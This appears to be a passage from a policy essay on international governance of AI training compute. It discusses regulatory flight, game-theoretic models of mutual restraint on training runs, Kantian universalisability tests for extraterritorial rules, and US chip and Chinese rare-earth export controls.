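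Such duties would cover few customers, since only a handful of companies need that much computing power. Splitting a run among providers to stay below a threshold would be awkward. If regulators set the threshold just above today's largest models, and the next generation needs ten times as much computation, a developer would have to find more than ten providers with enough chips. Developers that own their data centres are harder to supervise, because the provider is also the customer and has a strong incentive to protect itself.

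Heim and colleagues argue that one country should not impose these duties alone. Providers already have data centres in many countries, and customers can reach them remotely, so both could shift to places with lighter rules. The stricter country would then lose business and, as a result, see less of what developers are doing. Risky projects would be the most likely to leave. Some governments might even advertise their lax rules, as Ireland attracted multinationals with low corporate taxes.

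Heim and colleagues propose an international body, modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, to align the rules and share information. Between allies, an American provider could report on a customer to the customer's own government, which might ease the privacy disputes that have repeatedly disrupted data transfers between Europe and the United States. The United States and its partners could also require countries to adopt the duties in exchange for access to advanced chips. Heim and colleagues concede that this might damage the American chip industry and would work only while the partners keep their lead in chips. They also say that more research is needed on how readily companies would move.

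Since 2024, governments have adopted parts of this plan but not the common rules. The American executive order that Heim and colleagues used as their case study is no longer in force. The Diffusion Rule came close to their idea of trading chips for safeguards, but it never operated. It would have offered large quantities to "entities and destinations willing to abide by certain safety and security mitigations", in the words of Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security changed its licensing policy for exports of some chips to China. One condition in the Federal Register text is that the recipient rigorously screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. The November rule then required suppliers to find out whom data centres serve almost anywhere in the world.

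So customer checks have spread, but through American export licences and for a narrower purpose than Heim and colleagues proposed. They wanted providers to help enforce safety rules on every frontier developer, including American ones. The November rule does not require operators to ask whether American customers have tested their models for dangerous abilities.

This approach makes the rule harder to escape, because an operator would have to give up American chips, not just build in another country. But it makes the whole system depend on America's advantage as a chip supplier, which is the weakness Heim and colleagues identified. If a good Chinese chip arrived, a condition attached to Nvidia's products probably wouldn't survive, though a common standard that Malaysia and Sweden had helped to write might.

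### What holds developers in place

People who doubt the threat of flight point to chips, customers and staff. All of these do tie developers down, but to different things.

Developers can move a training run only to places where they can get chips. Moving also gains them less because market rules like Europe's apply to what they sell there, wherever the model was trained. Neither limit ties a run to a particular country, so a developer with good access to chips can train a model in Norway and sell it in France.

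Staff keep the company where it is, but they have little effect on where it trains its models, because they can supervise a training run remotely. Their attachment to California gives the home state power over the developer. If California or the United States regulated its companies' training wherever it took place, a developer could escape the rules only by moving its headquarters and perhaps many of its staff, which is the slowest and most expensive move.

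A government that wants to limit training can partly control the risk that it moves abroad through its choice of what to regulate. Developers can most easily avoid a duty that applies only to data centres within the country's borders. Duties on the developer, the chips or the finished product are harder to avoid, but they reach further into other countries' affairs.

The reply also applies better to large companies than to small or secretive ones. OpenAI has customers, investors and a chip supply to protect. A group that wants a model for cyberattacks may not need to tell its customers where it trained the model, so it would expect to lose little by moving. As training becomes more efficient, such a group will also need fewer chips and have more places to hide.

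The evidence supports the claim that outright bans push developers abroad, since a developer that cannot train at home has a strong reason to move. It gives much less support to the claim that modest testing or reporting duties would drive out a country's AI developers, especially from a country with as much computing power as the United States. The carbon studies suggest that controls do affect where new data centres are built, but gradually, so a government that watched only for departures could miss the effect for years.

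Better data may come after 17 February 2027, the November rule's deadline for existing operators. If the rule works and BIS grants few licences, some chips in Johor should become available and rental prices there may fall. Chinese developers might move their training runs to Chinese chips at home, try unconnected sites below the threshold or look for operators willing to hide them. The first figures will probably exaggerate how many developers have stopped, as they did with the miners in 2021.

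## Reciprocity, and whether every state could follow the same rule

Developers find it hard to escape a rule that applies wherever the chips go, because they have nowhere else to buy them. But other governments can retaliate, and some of them supply goods that American companies need. A state that claims power over training abroad therefore faces two separate arguments. Reciprocity concerns what other states will do in return. For example, if Washington cuts Chinese developers off from chips in Malaysia, Beijing might cut American factories off from magnets. Universalisability concerns whether a rule would be acceptable if every state in the same position followed it, even if none of them plans to.

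These arguments can lead to opposite conclusions. The United States can impose a harsh rule on Malaysia with little fear of retaliation, but it would be very unlikely to accept the same rule from anyone else. And every government might accept a worldwide limit on training, yet have good reason not to obey it alone.

### Restraint as a repeated game

The American political scientist Robert Axelrod studied reciprocity in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) with a game called the prisoner's dilemma. Imagine that two governments have each promised not to allow training runs above a certain size. In each round, each of them either keeps the limit or breaks it, and Axelrod's numbers give the value of the result to the government choosing:

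| | Rival keeps the limit | Rival breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the limit | 3 | 0 |
| Break the limit | 5 | 1 |

If the two governments play only once, each does better by breaking the limit, whatever its rival does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the rival keeps the limit, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival breaks it. Both therefore break the limit and get 1, although both would have got 3 by keeping it.

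Repetition can change this. Let *w* be the weight a government puts on the next round compared with this one, which reflects both its patience and the chance that there will be a next round. If the rival answers a breach by abandoning the limit for good, the choice is between:

- keeping the limit: 3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3 ÷ (1 − w)
- breaking it: 5 + w + w² + … = 5 + w ÷ (1 − w)

Keeping the limit is at least as good as breaking it when 3 ≥ 5 − 4w, which means w must be at least 0.5. A government that cares about the next round at least half as much as this one therefore has enough reason to keep the limit.

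Axelrod also invited researchers to submit computer programs for two tournaments of the repeated game. Tit for tat, one of the simplest entries, won both. It keeps the limit in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. With these payoffs, tit for tat needs a weight of about 0.67, higher than permanent punishment needs, because a player can break the limit, accept one round of retaliation and break it again.

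Neither player has to trust or like the other, which makes the model attractive for governments that have no treaty and don't expect one. One of Axelrod's examples was the Western Front in the First World War, where soldiers who faced the same enemy for weeks often avoided shooting to kill as long as the other side did the same.

Some recent trade measures look like tit for tat. On 23 July 2026 the European Union added 14 mainland Chinese and Hong Kong companies to its sanctions over Russia. The next day China stopped exports of dual-use goods (civilian goods with military uses) to 14 European organisations, according to SMM's *China Puts EU Entities in Export Control Watchlist, Targeting Rare-Earth Supply Chains* (2026). Reciprocity can also take the form of an offer. Global Times' *China ready to continue facilitating review, approval of rare-earth export licenses* (2026) reports that in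 October China said it was ready to keep making rare-earth licences easier for Europe to get and hoped that Europe would help with licences for Chinese companies.

### Hidden training

A sanctions list is public, but a training run may not be. If a breach goes unpunished for two rounds, the government that broke the limit collects 5 twice before its payoff falls to 1. Keeping the limit is then worthwhile only if:

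3 ÷ (1 − w) ≥ 5 + 5w + w² ÷ (1 − w)

This simplifies to w² ≥ 0.5, or a weight of about 0.71. Each further round of delay adds another power of w:

| Rounds a breach pays before the rival responds | Weight needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.93 |

If a round lasts three months and both governments have a weight of 0.8, the limit holds as long as each can detect and answer a breach within nine months. That seems achievable for a limit of 10^26 FLOP, because a run of that size is hard to hide from a grid company. A run of 10^24 FLOP is much easier to hide, so a rival might not find out for years. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's strict limit could be safer if everyone obeyed it, but governments would have more reason to cheat unless inspectors had the access that the institute's draft treaty gives them.

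Detection may also depend on luck. If inspectors have a chance *q* of finding a breach in each round, the weight has to be at least 1 ÷ (1 + *q*). That minimum is 0.8 if the chance is 25% and 0.91 if it is 10%.

Inspectors can also report a breach that never happened. If they do so in 2% of rounds, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten years of three-month rounds is 55%. A government that abandoned the limit for good at the first report would probably end an agreement that nobody had broken. Jianzhong Wu and Axelrod found in 1995 that tit for tat coped better with errors if it sometimes let a breach pass, or if a player that had broken the rule by accident accepted the retaliation without retaliating in turn. But other governments are more tempted to cheat when they know a government is forgiving.

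### Where the game misleads

The model assumes that a rival can always take away the gains from cheating in later rounds, but a finished AI model is hard to take away. If it gave its owner a decisive lead, for example by speeding up the owner's AI research so much that nobody could catch up, retaliation would come too late. Suppose a breach has a probability *p* of bringing a payoff of 5 in every later round, and otherwise leads to punishment after one round. The weight a government must give future rounds to keep to the limit then rises to 0.5 ÷ (1 − p). At a 25% chance of a decisive lead, that weight is 0.67. At 50% it reaches 1, so a government that discounted the future at all would break the limit.

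Someone who thinks a superintelligence would kill everyone should use different payoffs. For them, breaking the limit is worth far less than 5 even if the rival never responds, so no threat of retaliation is needed to deter them. The outcome then depends mainly on whether the other government shares that belief, which the repeated game does little to explain.

Unequal power can also weaken the stronger state's reason to keep the limit. The United States has most of the world's AI computing power, so it might expect to do fairly well in an unrestrained race. If mutual breach is worth 2.5 to it instead of 1, it needs a weight of 0.8 to keep the limit, and if mutual breach is worth 3, no weight gives it a reason to. A weaker state can make up for this by retaliating in a field where it is stronger. China, for example, is behind in chips but well ahead in rare earths, the metals used in high-performance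 magnets.

Punishment is harder to target when more states are involved. If one of ten states breaks the limit and the other nine respond by resuming large training runs, they punish each other as well. They could instead deny chips to the cheat, but each would prefer that another state lose the sales. In Axelrod's 1986 simulations of this problem, which had twenty players, norms tended to collapse unless players also punished those who had failed to punish a cheat. Governments sometimes do this, as when the United States threatens countries that tolerate evasion of its chip rules, but only a state with enough power can make such a threat.

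### Kant's test and the wording of a rule

Universalisability goes back to Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). His formula of universal law tells people to act only on principles, which he calls maxims, that they could at the same time will as laws for everyone. A man who needs money might promise to repay a loan, knowing he can't. If everybody in need did this, nobody would believe such promises, and he couldn't get the loan that way. Kant's second test rules out maxims that everyone could follow but that no one could reasonably want everyone to follow. A world in which nobody helps anyone is possible, but a person who will someday need help cannot reasonably want it.

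Kant wrote the formula for people, so extending it to states takes some liberty. But in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) he applied a related test to governments, condemning claims against others that a state could pursue only by keeping them secret.

The result depends heavily on how one words the maxim. Here are three ways to describe the American claim over chips abroad:

| Rule | If every state follows it |
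|---|---|
| The United States may control the use of Nvidia chips anywhere | Nothing changes, because only one state can follow it |
| A state may control how foreigners use any product that depends on its exports | China may control machines that contain its magnets |
| A state may refuse its exports for weapons work if it publishes its conditions | Many states could accept this, and many already have similar laws |

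A government can pass the test too easily by writing its own name, or a detail that only it satisfies, into the rule. It can also fail too easily if the rule leaves out its reason for acting. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe complained in 1958 that Kant's test was useless without a way to decide which descriptions of an action are relevant.

One reasonable safeguard is for a government to include a detail in its rule only if it would accept that detail as relevant in another state's rule. The risk of weapons development passes this test, since Washington would expect Beijing to care about it too. "Because the chips are American" is a claim about origin, so Washington can use it only if it also accepts the same argument about Chinese magnets, Dutch machines and Korean memory.

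### If every supplier controlled use

An AI data centre relies on all five possible members of a supplier club, and on China for rare earths. If all six governments controlled its use, a Malaysian operator would need six permissions. Even if each government independently approved 90% of requests, only 53% would get all six approvals. The operator could also receive contradictory orders, for example if Washington barred it from serving Chinese companies while Beijing required it to treat them equally.

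A supplier that uses foreign users' reliance on its goods as a source of power is doing something like making Kant's false promise. If every supplier did this, buyers would try to stop relying on them. China has already started, telling new data-centre projects that receive state funds in November 2025 to use only Chinese AI chips, according to The Straits Times' *How China has expanded its economic toolkit during its trade truce* (2026). But the comparison is imperfect, because a lender can refuse the next false promise immediately, while replacing an advanced chip factory takes many years.

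Host states would object most, along with countries that supply nothing essential and would have to obey rules without being able to make any. The best reply is that a supplier only sets conditions on its own goods, and buyers who dislike those conditions can go to another supplier. This is a good reply unless a single country has the only usable product.

### China's rare-earth controls of October 2025

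China gave this rule a real test. On 9 October 2025 its commerce ministry, MOFCOM, published a requirement that foreign companies get its permission before moving certain rare-earth products from one foreign country to another. Under MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), companies would need a permit for:

- magnets and some chipmaking materials manufactured abroad, and components containing them, if listed Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the item's value;
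- listed items produced abroad with Chinese technology for mining, refining, recycling or magnet-making;
- listed items that originally came from China.

A Japanese factory selling a $10,000 motor to Germany would need a permit from Beijing if the motor's magnets contained $15 worth of Chinese dysprosium, or 0.15% of the price. The factory would also have to give the German buyer a declaration explaining that Chinese rules applied to any further export.

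The technology clause is less clear. In the English translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, it covers items that use both Chinese rare earths and Chinese technology. White & Case, in *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls*, reads it as covering rare earths from any country. On that reading, an Australian refinery using Chinese methods on Australian ore could need Beijing's permission to supply Japan.

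MOFCOM would in principle refuse permits for military users, for companies on its control lists and for subsidiaries at least 50% owned by such a company. It would decide case by case on items for making chips at 14 nanometres or below, a category that includes all the chips used in frontier training, and on items for AI research with potential military uses. Humanitarian exports would need only a notice afterwards.

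*China imposes extraterritorial export control measures over rare earth items* (2025), by the American law firm Jones Day, matches most of the notice to three American rules: the foreign direct product rule, the limit on how much controlled content a foreign product may contain, and the rule that extends controls to affiliates of listed companies. China had never used a foreign direct product rule before, according to CSIS's *China’s New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains* (2025), which traces the American version to 1959.

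China's rule differed from the American one. The usual American threshold for controlled content is 25%, or 10% for a few sanctioned countries, and zero for some advanced chip technology. Mayer Brown (2025) points out that China's controls also cover many commercial items regardless of whether they are used in national security. But MOFCOM regulated exports, not what a company did with a magnet it already had. BIS went further in November 2026, when it put obligations on data-centre operators that hold chips after export, as WilmerHale describes. If China copied that rule as well, it could order a data centre in Sweden to stop training models for an American defence contractor because the cooling fans contained Chinese magnets.

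Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said the rule gave China control over "basically the entire global economy in the technology supply chain", according to MarketBeat. President Trump called it "very hostile" and threatened new tariffs. Neil Thomas, a China analyst at the Asia Society, was less surprised, saying in the same report that "China is learning from the best".

Greer's objection doesn't prove that the United States rejects every form of supplier control. An American official could say that China's threshold was absurdly low and covered ordinary motors, whereas the United States restricts only a narrow range of powerful chips. That distinction would be fair if American rules covered only dangerous uses, but the rule on rented chips applies to a Chinese company that wants 800 H100s to train a translation program. To defend its own rule and condemn China's, Washington needs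 a principle that separates the two, and the claim that advanced AI is dangerous would justify the American rule only if it also applied to a translation program.

Beijing also has trouble with consistency. According to SMM's *The Scope of Rare Earth Items Subject to This Round of Controls* (2025), MOFCOM defended the controls as "internationally common practice", an argument about what every state may do. Yet in April 2026 China adopted regulations against improper foreign jurisdiction. State media reported that officials could use them against the spillover of other countries' content thresholds, the same device MOFCOM had just borrowed.

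In Article 4 of those regulations, China claims the power to govern conduct abroad that has an "appropriate connection" with China, including "on the basis of reciprocity", as translated in Geopolitechs' *China Unveils New Rules to Crack Down on “Malicious Entities”* (2026). Under Article 6, officials judging a foreign measure must look for the same kind of connection, a principle any state could accept. But they must also consider whether the measure harms China's interests, as almost any serious sanction would.

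### A suspension in exchange for a suspension

The timing suggests that the controls were retaliation. On 29 September 2025, BIS extended its restrictions to companies at least half-owned by firms on its blacklists. China's notices followed ten days later, as the trade scholar Cui points out in *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls*. According to TRT World's *Beijing blames US for raising trade tensions, defends rare earth curbs*, MOFCOM complained about recent American measures but gave the metals' military uses as its reason for the controls.

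After Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October, each government suspended its rule. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) describes the American suspension as made in exchange for China's. MOFCOM's *商务部、海关总署公告2025年第70号* (2025) suspended the October notices from 7 November 2025 until 10 November 2026. The clauses on foreign-made products were due to start on 1 December 2025, so they never took effect. The clause on goods of Chinese origin had applied for about four weeks. The suspension did not cover China's earlier rare-earth controls, from April 2025.

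China has since extended its suspension to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The United States extended its own to the same date in BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). Neither government has repealed the rules it suspended, and Global Trade Alert's *China* lists 11 January as the date the rare-earth notice will take effect.

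Within a month, each government gave up a rule it wanted in exchange for relief from one that hurt it. An argument about consistency probably could not have achieved this. But the exchange covered only those rules. A week after extending its side of the bargain, Washington issued the rule on rented chips, and Beijing threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Beijing did not immediately use minerals to retaliate. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that on 24 November it extended the suspension of a separate ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, though only until 27 January. The next day Washington announced plans for new tariffs, including 20% on Chinese goods.

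In Axelrod's game, two-month extensions encourage restraint by letting each government respond quickly to the other. But they also set a date after which neither has promised anything, and if both know which round is the last, each has a reason to break the limit in that round. The truce holds only as long as both expect another extension.

### If every home state kept its companies' training at home

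All states could follow this rule at once without interfering with one another. OpenAI would train in the United States, Alibaba in China and Mistral in France, and each government could inspect its own companies. Most of the world's training would stay where it is.

The Emirates and Malaysia would lose their chance to host foreign training runs, and a developer in a small country with expensive electricity would have nowhere suitable to train. Chinese developers would lose access to rented Nvidia chips even without American controls. The best reply to the host states is that running finished models creates plenty of business and usually has to happen near customers. That doesn't help the developer in the small country, but it might help to make an exception for countries that can't reasonably host a large run.

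The broader version, which bars companies from building any data centres abroad, does much worse. The United States wants the Emirates to invest heavily in America and wants TSMC to build chip factories in Arizona. If Taiwan kept its most valuable industry at home on the same principle, Washington would object. In Kant's terms, the United States could not will the rule as a law for everyone, because its own plans depend on other states not following it.

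The rule's wording also matters because governments disagree about what makes a state a company's home, as China's claim on Manus showed. If India and Canada claimed every Californian start-up founded by engineers they had educated, several states would have authority over the same companies. A rule based on a company's current headquarters is easier for everyone to follow, though companies can escape it by moving.

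### If every market regulated models wherever developers trained them

Europe and China already have versions of this rule. China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in China, including those provided from abroad, and require developers to use lawfully obtained training data. If every country had such rules, a developer would follow the rules of each market it wanted to enter.

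Rules about a model's behaviour can coexist fairly easily, because a company can filter answers differently in Paris and Shanghai. Rules about training are harder to combine. If one country forbids training on its citizens' posts and another requires enough local data to represent its population, a developer might need two models. A large company could perhaps afford that, but a small one would have to choose a market. Large markets would have much more influence than small ones.

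China objects when the EU intervenes in Chinese companies' affairs this way. In May 2026 its justice ministry said that a European investigation of Nuctech, which makes security scanners, was unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction, according to Xinhua's *China to bolster opening up with better legal framework for foreign-related affairs* (2026). The European Commission had earlier asked the company's European subsidiaries for emails stored in China. In August the ministry said the same of an inquiry into the online retailer JD.com's bid for a German company. It also forbade anyone to assist with the inquiry, so a company under such an inquiry can't obey both governments.

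Europe can reply that it is regulating companies that chose to do business there, and that it applies the same rules to its own companies. Every state could adopt this rule more easily than the other claims over foreign conduct, as long as each limits its conditions to risks in its own market. Demands for records kept abroad are more contentious, but governments could ease them by accepting each other's audits.

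### If every host permitted what it liked

Every state could consistently follow the rule that each state decides what happens on its own soil, and international law is already close to this rule. No operator would face conflicting orders from abroad. China largely relies on this principle when it complains about American chip rules, though it ignored the principle in its own rare-earth notice.

Suppose 20 countries could host a dangerous training run and each has a 95% chance of refusing it. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them refuse is only 36%. The philosophers Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. When any one of many actors can go ahead alone, the most optimistic one tends to decide for everybody. Hosts influence each other, so the true risk could be lower, but competition for investment could also make it higher.

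States that expect to suffer from an accident would object that the host is risking their safety. The host's best reply is that nobody has shown its training run will hurt anyone, and that letting foreign governments veto the run because it might cause harm would leave the host little independence. Wealthy states would certainly make the same argument if others tried to veto their projects.

International law has a compromise that could apply to AI training. In the *Trail Smelter* case, which ended in 1941, arbitrators held Canada responsible for fumes from a metalworks that had damaged farms in Washington State. A state may use its territory as it likes, but not in a way that causes serious injury to its neighbours. Almost every government could accept that wording for AI training, including those that host it. It would be hard to apply, because the arbitrators required clear and convincing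 evidence of damage, while restrictions on a training run are meant to take effect before any damage occurs.

### Do states owe their rivals consistency?

An American official might reject all of this on the grounds that governments have a duty to protect their own citizens, not to treat China as they would like China to treat them. The official might also argue that the two countries differ because a democracy can be trusted with powers that a dictatorship would abuse.

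Kant's test can accommodate real differences between states, but a government has to write them into its rule and then follow it. A government could adopt the rule that democracies may deny chips to dictatorships, but the United States does not follow that rule. BIS approves chips for state agencies in the Emirates, an absolute monarchy, while it requires licences for Brazil, a democracy. Nor does the United States limit its exemptions to security concerns that others would share. Chen Hong, a professor at East China Normal University, told Global Times that better terms for American companies showed that commercial interests were part of the calculation. Though Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper, a Japanese data-centre company might well agree with him.

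Consistency also matters to countries that are not rivals. The United States needs Malaysia to report where chips are and Sweden to tolerate American rules on Swedish companies. If the rule amounts to a privilege for whoever makes the best chip, these countries have less reason to help and more reason to look for another supplier. Consistency matters legally too, because states base their claims partly on what others have done without successful challenge. American lawyers will find it harder to call the next Chinese notice illegitimate after defending the November rule.

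The official is right that a government does not have to keep a limit that its rival is secretly breaking just because the world would be better if everyone kept it. It can adopt a conditional rule instead, and both arguments agree on this, but the wording again matters. If every state adopts the rule "I will stop when the others stop", they can all keep training indefinitely without breaking it. Tit for tat avoids this because it starts by cooperating. Governments that don't want to go first could agree to stop on the same date, provided each could check within a few months that the others had stopped too.
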